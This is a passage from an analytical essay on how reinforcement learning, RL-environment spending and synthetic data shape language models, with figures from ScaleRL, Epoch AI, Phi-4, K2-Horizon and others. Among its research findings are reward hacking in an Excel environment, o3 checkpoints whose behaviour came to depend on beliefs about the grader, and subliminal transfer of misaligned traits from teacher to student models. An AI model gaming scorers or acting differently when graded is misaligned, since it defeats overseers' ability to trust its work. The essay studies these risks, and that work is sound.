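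RL was still a bargain for developers, because they started with so little of it. If RL has share $s$ of training compute and the developer multiplies it by $k$, total training compute is multiplied by

$$1 - s + ks$$

In the worked example, where $s$ is 2%, ten times as much RL raises the total by only 19%. Once RL and pretraining are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that RL had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Starting from equal shares, another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about 500,000, which Ord rounds up to a million. He therefore expected that after roughly one more tenfold increase, RL could no longer grow without greatly raising the cost of training. He thought most gains after that would have to come from longer reasoning at inference time, which the developer pays for every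 time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of RL's gains come through longer reasoning but objects that the evidence on RL itself is thin. Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the total cost. Better methods and more varied tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then. The article also argues that the cost of longer reasoning falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Even with the higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate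 the abilities of small, cheap models.

The reply weakens the 10,000 figure but doesn't replace it. A better method can shift the curve or make it steeper, but Ord's cost calculation still applies once RL dominates the budget. Meta's smooth results also fit the pattern Ord describes, because log-linear growth means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute again. His forecast is weaker when it infers a halt from poor returns, because a developer may pay a high price for skills that no amount of human text would teach. Epoch AI points out that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference.

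### Fitted curves from ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues provide what the OpenAI charts lack, which is numbers on both axes. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing ways of doing RL, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights, and combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. They set aside 1,000 mathematics problems from the training collection, tested the model on them every 100 steps with 16 attempts per problem, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

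$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, and $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve climbs.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the longest ScaleRL run closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. ScaleRL had a higher ceiling ($A$) than the other published methods it was compared with, at 0.61, and three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about ±0.02. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only made the model reach it sooner. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised $A$ from 0.52 to 0.61 in one version. Replacing ScaleRL's loss formula with an older one left the ceiling about the same but lowered the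 curve's exponent, $B$, from 2.01 to 1.77. Under the equation, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, so this replacement raises the multiple from about 9 to about 12.

Those multiples differ greatly from Ord's 10,000, but the two measurements cover different things. The ScaleRL curve tracks one model training on one set of problems, and it soon flattens. OpenAI's curve spans two generations of models, and the company may have changed the tasks and methods between them. A long, steady rise may consist of many short curves, each of which flattens until the developer supplies something new. If so, developers need new tasks as well as more chips to keep RL growing, which would help explain their spending on RL environments.

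The study also suggests why RL's share might sometimes fall. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with one sixth as much RL compute. A developer that has reached the ceiling of one base model can therefore improve performance by pretraining a bigger one, and the added pretraining compute will lower RL's share. Cursor is doing this with SpaceXAI, training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

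It is unclear how far such forecasts extend beyond mathematics. Khatri and colleagues obtained similarly regular curves when they trained on mathematics and code together, but they tested mainly on problems similar to those in the training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted S-shaped and log-linear curves and found that the curves' accuracy depended on the mix of training tasks and the subject of the test.

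### Compute that the share leaves out

The share describes the final training run, which is only a small part of what a company spends on research. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with all spending on research compute:

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share going to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
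| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest goes to experiments, abandoned models and the production of synthetic data. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. But all three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than a released model. If RL made up half of a final run that used a tenth of a company's research compute, that RL would account for 5% of the total, and outsiders would not know how much of the other 90% also went to RL.

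Most of this omission is harmless for a question about the finished model, since a failed experiment doesn't alter the released weights. Synthetic data is an exception, because when a new model learns to predict text written by a model trained with RL, the new model's training counts as imitation in the accounts. For example, DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, but in that stage DeepSeek taught it to copy the reasoning of models from the R1 series, which had learned to reason through RL. Kourabi and Patel report that developers also save the logs of RL rollouts and use them in other stages of training. RL's share of training compute can therefore understate how much of a model's behaviour began as a response to reward.

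### Whether equal compute means equal influence

There is also an argument that RL's share of compute greatly overstates its influence. During pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but during RL it may need a thousand forward passes (each a run through the network that produces one token) to get one reward. If influence depended on how many times the model got feedback, RL would match pretraining only when it used about 99.9% of the compute. In the worked example, the model gets feedback on 20 trillion predictions in pretraining and receives 16 million rewards in RL, which is more than a million predictions per reward.

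Ord's Oxford Martin essay makes a related comparison in bits of information. It estimates that each pretraining token supplies about 3 bits for most of training, because a model that has already read a great deal can guess much of what comes next. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and 0.81 bits when it passes two of eight attempts. A rollout of 10,000 tokens at that pass rate therefore supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token. On these figures, the example model gets about 60 trillion bits from pretraining and at most 16 million from RL.

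The essay says that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is worth far more than other information. A developer can also give partial credit, which lets a reward carry more than one bit. These reservations matter a great deal for misalignment because most of the 60 trillion bits concern spelling, facts and the wording of forum comments. The rewards are few, but they nearly all push towards whatever the scorer accepts, and each one changes the probability of every token in its rollout. As the discussion of Byrnes's figures showed, choosing between an honest plan and a deceptive one may take a single bit, so the 16 million bits from rewards would be more than enough.

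The argument can also be tested. If influence followed the number of judged outcomes, the first reasoning models should have behaved almost exactly like their base models, since Ord estimates that RL added only about 1% to their training compute. Yet RL enabled them to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long, and it improved their answers even when the length stayed the same. The base models already had much of the knowledge they needed, so these gains are poor evidence that RL taught them mathematics, but they are good evidence that a small amount of RL can reorganise how a model works. The o3 checkpoints also suggest this, because their behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader as RL went on.

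The counting argument is therefore stronger for knowledge than for habits and aims. It also supports a narrower prediction in Ord's essay, that RL will produce deep skill in the subjects developers choose and less improvement elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues found something close to this when they trained two base models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, with the same RL on mathematics problems. Each run had 200 steps of 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, or about 1.6 million rewards. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding one improved and the other got worse, so the effect of the same amount of RL depended heavily on the model.

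## Spending on reinforcement-learning environments

In ScaleRL, the gains from RL flatten as compute grows, so developers who want more from RL need new tasks. They buy many of these from outside companies. The companies' prices and revenues give outsiders some idea of how wide a range of scored tasks models now train on, which they can't learn from RL's share of compute.

### One rollout through a copied spreadsheet

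In Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain describe an environment built around a simulated, working copy of Excel. The task is a written instruction, such as making a pivot table (a summary table) of revenue by region from raw sales data. The tools are the actions the model can take, such as clicking a cell or typing. The scorer compares the finished table with a reference solution. A reset then restores the original workbook so that every attempt starts from the same point.

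Suppose the sales sheet has 500 rows. The system opens a fresh copy and sends the model the instruction. The model sends a request to open the sheet, and a small server inside the environment turns the request into an action on the software and returns what is now on the screen. The model selects the data, inserts the table, puts regions in the rows and revenue in the values, and signals that it has finished. But it selected only 499 rows, so one region's total is wrong and the scorer gives the attempt 0. Other attempts at the task run at the same time, each in its own copy. According to Kourabi and Patel, the system Moonshot built for its Kimi models can run more than 10,000 such copies at once.

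If the scorer checks only the totals, a model can get full marks without making a pivot table, by adding up the revenue some other way and typing in the answers. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to this kind of reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment more often holds just one. Developers can make coding tasks automatically from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection, started with 450,000 proposed code changes and used a language model to write the installation instructions for each candidate. It kept a change only if some tests failed before it and passed after it, which left 21,336 tasks, or under 5%. A related project,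 SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of the same software by using a model to plant bugs in it. Kourabi and Patel think frontier developers probably combine the two methods.

### Prices, growing domains and the bottleneck

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI laboratories and frontier developers, half in calls and half in writing. Contracts for environments are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. The prices below are rough, but buyers and sellers agreed on the range for a single task.

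| Item | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |
| Compute used to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize, a seller of software-engineering tasks |

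Copied websites are cheap at this scale. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds, and even 500 would cost only $10 million. Tasks cost more in total because a developer needs so many. Mechanize estimates that the compute spent on a $200 task costs twelve times as much as the task itself, so a buyer who saves money on a poor task may waste far more on training. Mechanize profits from this argument, but the reasoning holds even if its estimate is somewhat high.

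The first environments covered mathematics and coding. Demand for mathematics may now be shrinking because the skills carry over less well to other work. Coding remains in heavy demand, and its environments increasingly resemble a programmer's whole working day, with an issue tracker and an editor as well as tests. The major new area is office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. One founder, who would benefit from the growth, expected it to "explode". Later evidence also suggests growing demand for environments, though it too comes from sellers. Scale AI, a large data supplier, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*).

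Halluminate, the company in Shao's title, makes environments for finance. In August it tested seven frontier models on 88 tasks that deal professionals had adapted from real private-equity transactions. One task required the model to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best model averaged 51%. Models left out required changes or followed instructions that had since been replaced. Halluminate builds environments to train models to avoid such failures.

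The bottleneck that interviewees named is making more tasks without making worse ones. Experts are fairly easy to find, they said, but hard to manage, and a buyer has to make sure that contractors aren't simply getting a chatbot to write the tasks. The difficulty must also suit the model. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ rollouts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

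If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, eight rollouts have only a 15% chance of including at least one success, while 64 have a 73% chance. Several interviewees therefore wanted a minimum success rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. So part of the growth in spending only pays for replacing tasks that have become too easy.

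### What buyers spend and sellers earn

The best-known figure for planned spending on environments comes from The Information, a technology-news site. According to Barber and Denain, it reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. ForkLog, another news site, put OpenAI's planned spending at about $1 billion for 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030, but that includes payments to human experts.

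Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower estimate of Anthropic's spending, tens of millions of dollars a year across sellers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing invests in this market, and Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, lists it among Bespoke's backers, alongside insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An investor has more reason to exaggerate the market's size than to understate it, which makes the low figure more believable. Both figures may also be right, because Wing counted early contracts with some sellers, while the billion-dollar figure was a budget under discussion.

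Either amount is small next to compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six months of a $1 billion annual budget would be about 8% of that, and six months of Wing's figure would be less than 1%. The estimate also allows a rough check on the $1 billion plan. That budget would buy five million tasks at $200 each, and training on them at Mechanize's $2,400 per task would cost $12 billion, about what Anthropic would spend in a year on all of those uses of compute. If Anthropic did spend the $1 billion, it must have bought mostly expensive tasks or put much of the money into software and staff.

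Among sellers, Mercor, a data company that hires experts for AI developers, has the most reliable figures. They come from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Fleet, which develops and sells copies of workplace software, is smaller, but its figures reflect spending on environments more directly because environments are its main business. The Information got those figures in April from one unnamed person who knew about Fleet's fundraising.

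| Seller | Revenue | Main customers | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind; 91% from makers of foundation models | Company documents; customers as told to investors |
| Surge | Close to $1 billion a year in January 2026 | Western developers, and probably Moonshot and Z.ai | Estimates by Kourabi and Patel |
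| Fleet | From $1 million a year in late 2025 to over $60 million in April 2026 | AI developers | One unnamed person; latest quarter times four |
| Halluminate | "Mid-eight figures" a year in October 2026 | Four of the top five closed-model laboratories in the US | Its chief executive |

The two largest companies sell much more than environments. Surge had reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, before it set up a unit to build environments (Dataconomy, *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, 2025). Mercor bought the environment maker Deeptune only in July 2026, and Mercor's chief executive had already backed Deeptune (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026). Fleet's growth is better evidence of rising demand, but $60 million a year is only $15 million a quarter, which a few seven-figure contracts could account for. Prime Intellect instead runs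 an open hub of environments for smaller developers and sells them the computing power to use it.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to lower prices through competition, and that OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Both approaches make spending a poor measure of how much reinforcement learning a model undergoes. If Anthropic gets lower prices, its spending could fall while the number of tasks rises.

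### Human judgement as a score

Much of this money goes to contractors. Mercor pays its contractors 60–70% of what it bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Kourabi and Patel report that such contractors include doctors, lawyers and bankers, who design tasks in their own fields, write the expected solutions, and specify what should earn a reward.

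In imitation learning, a lawyer writes a contract and the model learns to produce similar text. For a reinforcement-learning environment, the same lawyer might write a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each, which could require that the contract name both parties, limit liability and use the latest agreed price. Another model then marks each of the first model's attempts against the rubric. The lawyer still sets the standard but no longer writes the contract, and the model may meet that standard in a way no lawyer would.

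Grading by rubric also differs from RL from human preferences, where people judge answers that a model has already given. Whoever writes a rubric has to imagine the answers in advance. If the lawyer forgets to say that the other client's files are confidential, a contract that quotes from them scores as well as one that doesn't. A human rater would probably notice the quotes. The omission affects every rollout of that task, and possibly thousands of tasks if the developer uses the rubric as a template.

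The growth of environments is only partly the change Silver and Sutton hope for, because a rubric is still a person's judgement made beforehand. Tests that run a program are closer to the measured consequences they want, although people usually wrote those tests too. Kourabi and Patel report that humans still write most rubrics, but that some companies are trying to have models do it. If that succeeds, human judgement will still enter indirectly, through what the rubric-writing model learned from people.

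### What money can measure, and better units

Spending is good evidence of how training is changing and which tasks it uses. Sellers, buyers and analysts all describe a move from short problems with checkable answers to long office tasks, and they are unlikely to have made this up together. Marks and colleagues expected the persona account to weaken if developers trained models on tasks with no human counterpart, but people do expense reports and company acquisitions, and write about them at length. The purchases are therefore evidence of more reinforcement learning, but not of the kind that would most worry Marks and colleagues.

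Spending on environments is an unreliable measure of how much RL changed a model. It can overstate the change because some buyers use environments only to produce successful rollouts for a model to imitate. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer this, and that sellers often can't tell how customers use their products. Other environments are useless, such as hastily made websites full of bugs. Training that involves the physical world can also inflate spending, since a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. But purchases can understate the change too, because they leave out tasks that a developer makes itself. One founder saw "substantially more in-housing", and Google has little need to buy copies of office software because it already owns Sheets, Docs and Gmail.

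Spending on environments is only loosely connected to how much practice a model gets. DeepSeek trained its model on 24,667 coding tasks, which would have cost between $5 million and $49 million at $200 to $2,000 each. It extracted them from GitHub, presumably for much less.

Better units would describe the practice itself. The number of tokens a model generates in RL, which determines RL's share of compute, is

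$$G = M \times n \times \ell$$

where $M$ is the number of distinct tasks, $n$ the rollouts per task and $\ell$ the average length of a rollout in tokens. One million tasks with 16 rollouts each and 10,000 tasks with 1,600 rollouts each use the same compute if the rollouts are equally long. But the first model has practised on a hundred times as many tasks, and the second has had far more chances to find the flaws in each scorer. Only $M$ and $n$ reveal the difference.

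DeepSeek's count is a published value of $M$, but only for coding. *Rufus-Air* reports the length of coding rollouts only as a broad range of actions, with no average. Wu's doubling time can't replace that average, because his idea of complexity combines longer rollouts with harder reasoning and more files. A third useful measure is the share of tasks and scorers that models wrote, since it would show how far models have replaced human judgement. Kourabi and Patel describe the methods that produce such tasks but don't give their share. A developer could calculate all three measures from its training logs without revealing the tasks.

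## Data disclosures: how much training text people wrote

Models write a growing share of the text that later models learn from. Learning to predict that text is still imitation, but no longer of people. How far a model has moved from human text therefore depends on how much of its training data people wrote and what the rest was like.

### Four kinds of model-written text

"Synthetic data" covers four practices, and some take training much further from people than others.

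When a model rephrases a document that a person wrote, the facts and opinions remain the person's, but the model chooses the wording and may leave things out. In a test in Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2, training once on each of ten rewordings of a passage led to 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, against 23.8% for training ten times on the original. Translation also keeps the source's content while the model chooses the wording. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a model translate English web documents into Indian languages.

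Text that a model writes from scratch has no single human original. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a family of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team generated 259 million programming exercises by prompting OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, each time with one of 1,304 standard algorithms, a snippet of real code, and randomly chosen settings for difficulty, style and subject. Although the prompts varied, 73% of the exercises ended with "Good luck!". The team had to remove the phrase, and a subtler pattern would be much harder to notice.

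A third practice, called distillation, is to train a model on a stronger model's answers. The K2 Team gave about 250 million mathematics problems to GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and kept 1.2 trillion tokens of their reasoning and answers. Both teachers had gone through RL, so the student, like DeepSeek-V3, imitates behaviour that rewards helped to shape. Distillation can also cover ethics. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026), the company had a Qwen3 model write out the reasoning for multiple-choice questions built from existing collections of moral situations and norms.

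Finally, a model can learn from its own rollouts, as in ordinary RL, where the tokens it generates count towards RL's share of compute. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model gives the student feedback on each token of the student's own attempts. NVIDIA (2026) explains that this fits training to what the student would produce in use. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers, each specialised in a domain. The student is still imitating, but it imitates another model's judgement of text the student wrote, and a person may have written only the task.

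Developers also combine these practices. K2-Horizon's data includes 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogue that GPT-OSS made by rewriting Qwen3's reasoning, so "rephrased" text doesn't always have a human original. Some synthetic data contains no prose written by a model. The K2 Team added questions, such as how often the letter "g" occurs, to human-written web pages and had a program compute the answers.

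### Shares in technical reports

A synthetic share can refer to the text a developer collected or to the text the model read, and these can be very different because developers repeat some sources more than others. If source $i$ has $U_i$ distinct tokens and the model reads it $e_i$ times, its share of training is

$$\frac{U_i e_i}{\sum_j U_j e_j}$$

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the amount of each kind of text used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 and the number of times it was repeated. Phi-4 was trained on 290 billion tokens of new model-written text 13.8 times and 290 billion tokens of web pages rewritten by models 5.2 times, but on 1.3 trillion tokens of filtered web text only 1.2 times. Model-written text made up 55% of the training tokens, counting repeats, but only 18% of the distinct text. Both shares exclude an unknown amount of synthetic code.

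Few other reports allow this comparison, but *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), on the earlier Phi-1.5, does. Models wrote about 78% of Phi-1.5's 27 billion distinct training tokens and at least 80% of the 150 billion tokens used to train it, counting repeats. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states how much synthetic text its data supplier generated, but this gives the synthetic share of the training mix only if all of that text was used. *Motif 3* (2026) traces about 70% of its corpus to NVIDIA's public releases, but those combine human and synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a wholly synthetic collection generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and a model with 600 million weights trained on it.

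| Model | Stage and denominator | Share written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (2023) | Pretraining, 150 billion tokens read | At least 80% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | Pretraining, about 10 trillion tokens read | 55%, plus part of the code |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Pretraining, 15.5 trillion tokens read | Some rephrased text, share not published |
| K2-V2 (December 2025) | Pretraining, about 12 trillion tokens read | Roughly 10% |
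| Trinity Large (February 2026) | Pretraining mix of 20 trillion tokens | About 40%, if all the generated text went in |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Pretraining, 20 trillion tokens read | Filtered and synthetic web text together about 46% |
| Motif 3 (August 2026) | Pretraining, about 12.5 trillion tokens read | About 70% from partly synthetic releases |
| SYNTH model (September 2026) | All training | 100% |
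| Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | Continued pretraining, 100 billion tokens | Indian-language text 10%, synthetic and natural together |
| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | Pretraining, 22 trillion tokens read | About 45%, probably more |

K2-Horizon's stated total of 10 trillion synthetic tokens is probably an undercount. In the candidate mix on which the team based its final one, four largely synthetic categories (mathematical reasoning, code reasoning, instruction data and "behaviors" such as planning) make up 45% of tokens, which alone accounts for the 10 trillion. But the "web" category, another 37% of the mix, includes NVIDIA web collections in which about three quarters of the tokens are synthetic. If half of the web category were synthetic, models would have written over 60% of the mix.

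The same team had been much more cautious about synthetic text a year earlier. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a deliberately conservative pretraining mix with about 950 billion words of synthetic questions and answers, or roughly a tenth of the run at 1.3 tokens per word. Across the 2026 reports, a synthetic share of a third or more looks ordinary for open models, though one team's change of mind doesn't establish an industry trend.

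The disclosures also show that only a few models write the synthetic text. Motif 3 and K2-Horizon both used NVIDIA's releases, and Qwen3 models wrote data for both K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3 Ultra. South Korea's SK Telecom also used stronger open models to write new data for its latest model, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Undesirable behavior in a widely used teacher model could therefore spread to competing models.

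### What closed developers must disclose

The leading closed developers publish much less. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists public internet data, data from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 lists data the company generated internally among its sources. Neither card gives the share of training text that people wrote.

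The law requires somewhat more disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. In its section on synthetic data, providers state whether they used any, of what type, and which models on the market produced it. They report the total amount of text only in broad bands, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens, and don't have to report what fraction was synthetic. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to state whether they used synthetic data generation, but explaining its purpose is optional.

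A truthful answer under either law could thus reveal little about how much of the training text people wrote. It could resemble NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Super, which gives the exact number of training tokens (15,573,172,908,990) and datasets (153) but labels the collection method "Hybrid: Automated, Human, Synthetic". That label would fit a corpus that was 1% synthetic or 99% synthetic.

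### Machine-written text on the web

Even the text that developers count as natural may not come from people. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a detector over 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and reported in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new articles. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles published before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. With a false-positive rate $f$ and a miss rate $m$, a measured share $q$ implies a true share of

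$$\frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

This changes a measured 50% to 48%, so the known errors make little difference. The unknown errors matter more, because the miss rate was measured on one model's unedited output, and a detector may do worse with other models or with drafts that a person has revised. The share of articles can also differ from the share of training tokens, because developers filter out most low-quality pages and their archives go back many years. K2-V2's team treated the number of years a document had stayed online as a sign of quality, which also favours pages older than chatbots.

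A shortage of human text may be one reason developers use models to write training data. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, it had forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024. It moved that date to about 2028 after finding evidence that carefully filtered web pages can be as useful as books and that models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

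By that estimate, a 22-trillion-token run uses a small part of what exists. Developers are short of text they consider good. The K2 Team scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web documents and placed only 28% in its top two quality tiers. The team also wanted text that people seldom write, such as every step of working through a problem. Abdin and colleagues add that a human author may work out the answer beforehand and put it first, whereas a model that predicts one token at a time learns more easily from text in which each step follows from the last. These reasons would remain even if human text were unlimited.

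### Model collapse and the best mixture

Could models that learn from models get steadily worse? Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a series of small language models, each on text from the one before. The output degraded over the generations, beginning with the loss of rare content. The mechanism is simple. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain bird and a model writes 10,000 sentences, the chance that none mentions it is

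$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%$$

The next model then has no text about the bird to learn from, and no later model can recover what was lost. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the models degraded only slightly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. For linear regression, a simple model that can be analysed exactly, they proved that the error due to noise grows with the number of rounds $n$ as

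$$E_{\text{replace}} \propto n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{add}} \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten rounds, replacing the old data with new synthetic data each time multiplies the first round's error by 10, while adding the synthetic data to the old data multiplies it by 1.55. When data is added, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so it does less harm. Small language models showed the same pattern. Developers keep their archives of human text, so their practice is closer to adding than to replacing, and collapse in this strict sense is a weak objection to current synthetic data.

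Loss of variety is a more realistic worry. The K2 Team measured variety by compressing the text, because repetitive text compresses better. An early version of its reasoning data was clearly more repetitive than natural text, while the final version nearly matched it. The team did not check most of its synthetic answers for correctness. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict filtering would reduce variety.

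In controlled studies, the best proportion of synthetic text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) mixed several kinds with Common Crawl. For high-quality rephrased text, the best share was consistently about 30%. For text rewritten as questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For newly written textbook-style material, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the shares for rephrased text.

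*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share rose with model size, from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion weights to about 25% for one with 6 billion. But the larger model's runs at that scale included only 0%, 12.5% and 25%, so its best share was the highest one tried.

Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model without any original web text. Compared with an earlier Phi model, it gained 12.1 points on a coding test and lost 14.8 points on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Replacing half of the newly generated text with rewritten web pages cut the loss to 7.7 points. This supports treating newly generated text and rewritten web pages separately, since rewriting preserves much more of what people know.

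Results from small models can also mislead. When the K2 Team trained models with 1.5 billion weights, a mix with about 62% of its data in the four largely synthetic categories averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, and a mix with about 45% averaged 36.6. For a 31-billion-weight model, the team forecast the reverse, with 55.1 for the first mix and 57.4 for the second, and it followed the forecast. That forecast is a long extrapolation, to about 340 times as many training tokens as in the largest run it was based on.

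Choosing between real and synthetic text sometimes makes almost no difference to a model's scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) continued training one model for 10 billion tokens on real web text, synthetic rephrasings or both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively.

These scores mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and code. A training mixture that replaces forum quarrels and novels with millions of pages in the voice of a helpful assistant could leave the scores unchanged and still alter a model's character. On the persona account of Marks and colleagues, that might be reassuring, because it narrows the range of characters the model learns. But the model would also learn less of the range of human behaviour that makes its failures recognisable, and it would inherit any faults the assistant had.

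### Subliminal learning

A model may pass a fault to another model through text that contains no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on those numbers alone sometimes acquired the teacher's preference. In one test, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% afterwards.

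A teacher can also pass on harmful traits this way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output before training the student on it. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none.

The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same weights, or very similar ones. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher's training has changed its weights by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the numbers respond to small changes in its weights. One small step of training the student to copy the teacher's outputs, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's weights by

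$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about. If the two models started from unrelated weights, the same change in weights would have different effects in each, and the argument would fail. Transfer between different base models also mostly failed in the experiments. The proof covers only one small step, so it explains why a trait can pass to the student but not how strongly.

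The 2026 paper's title argues for a further condition, the use of LoRA, which reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. If the effect does depend on LoRA, it should not arise when a developer trains all of a model's weights, as in pretraining. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on its models can't show whether LoRA is necessary. However, Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect without LoRA in a small image classifier. A student trained only on a teacher's irrelevant outputs on random noise could then recognise more than half of handwritten digits.

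If shared starting weights are necessary, most of K2-Horizon's pretraining data poses no risk through this route, because the models started from fresh weights and the text came from other companies' models. The models can still pick up habits like "Good luck!", but those are visible in the text. The risk is greater when a model learns from its own earlier rollouts, or from specialist teachers that share its base. A developer can't remove that risk by filtering the text for bad content. It would need to record which model wrote each document and which base that model came from. The EU template covers part of that record, the names of the models that produced the data, but AB 2013 does not require those names.

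## Comparing trained models with their base models

Researchers who have the weights of both the base model and the finished model can directly measure how differently the two behave. Figures on compute and data only describe what went into the finished model.

### How far a reward can move a rare action

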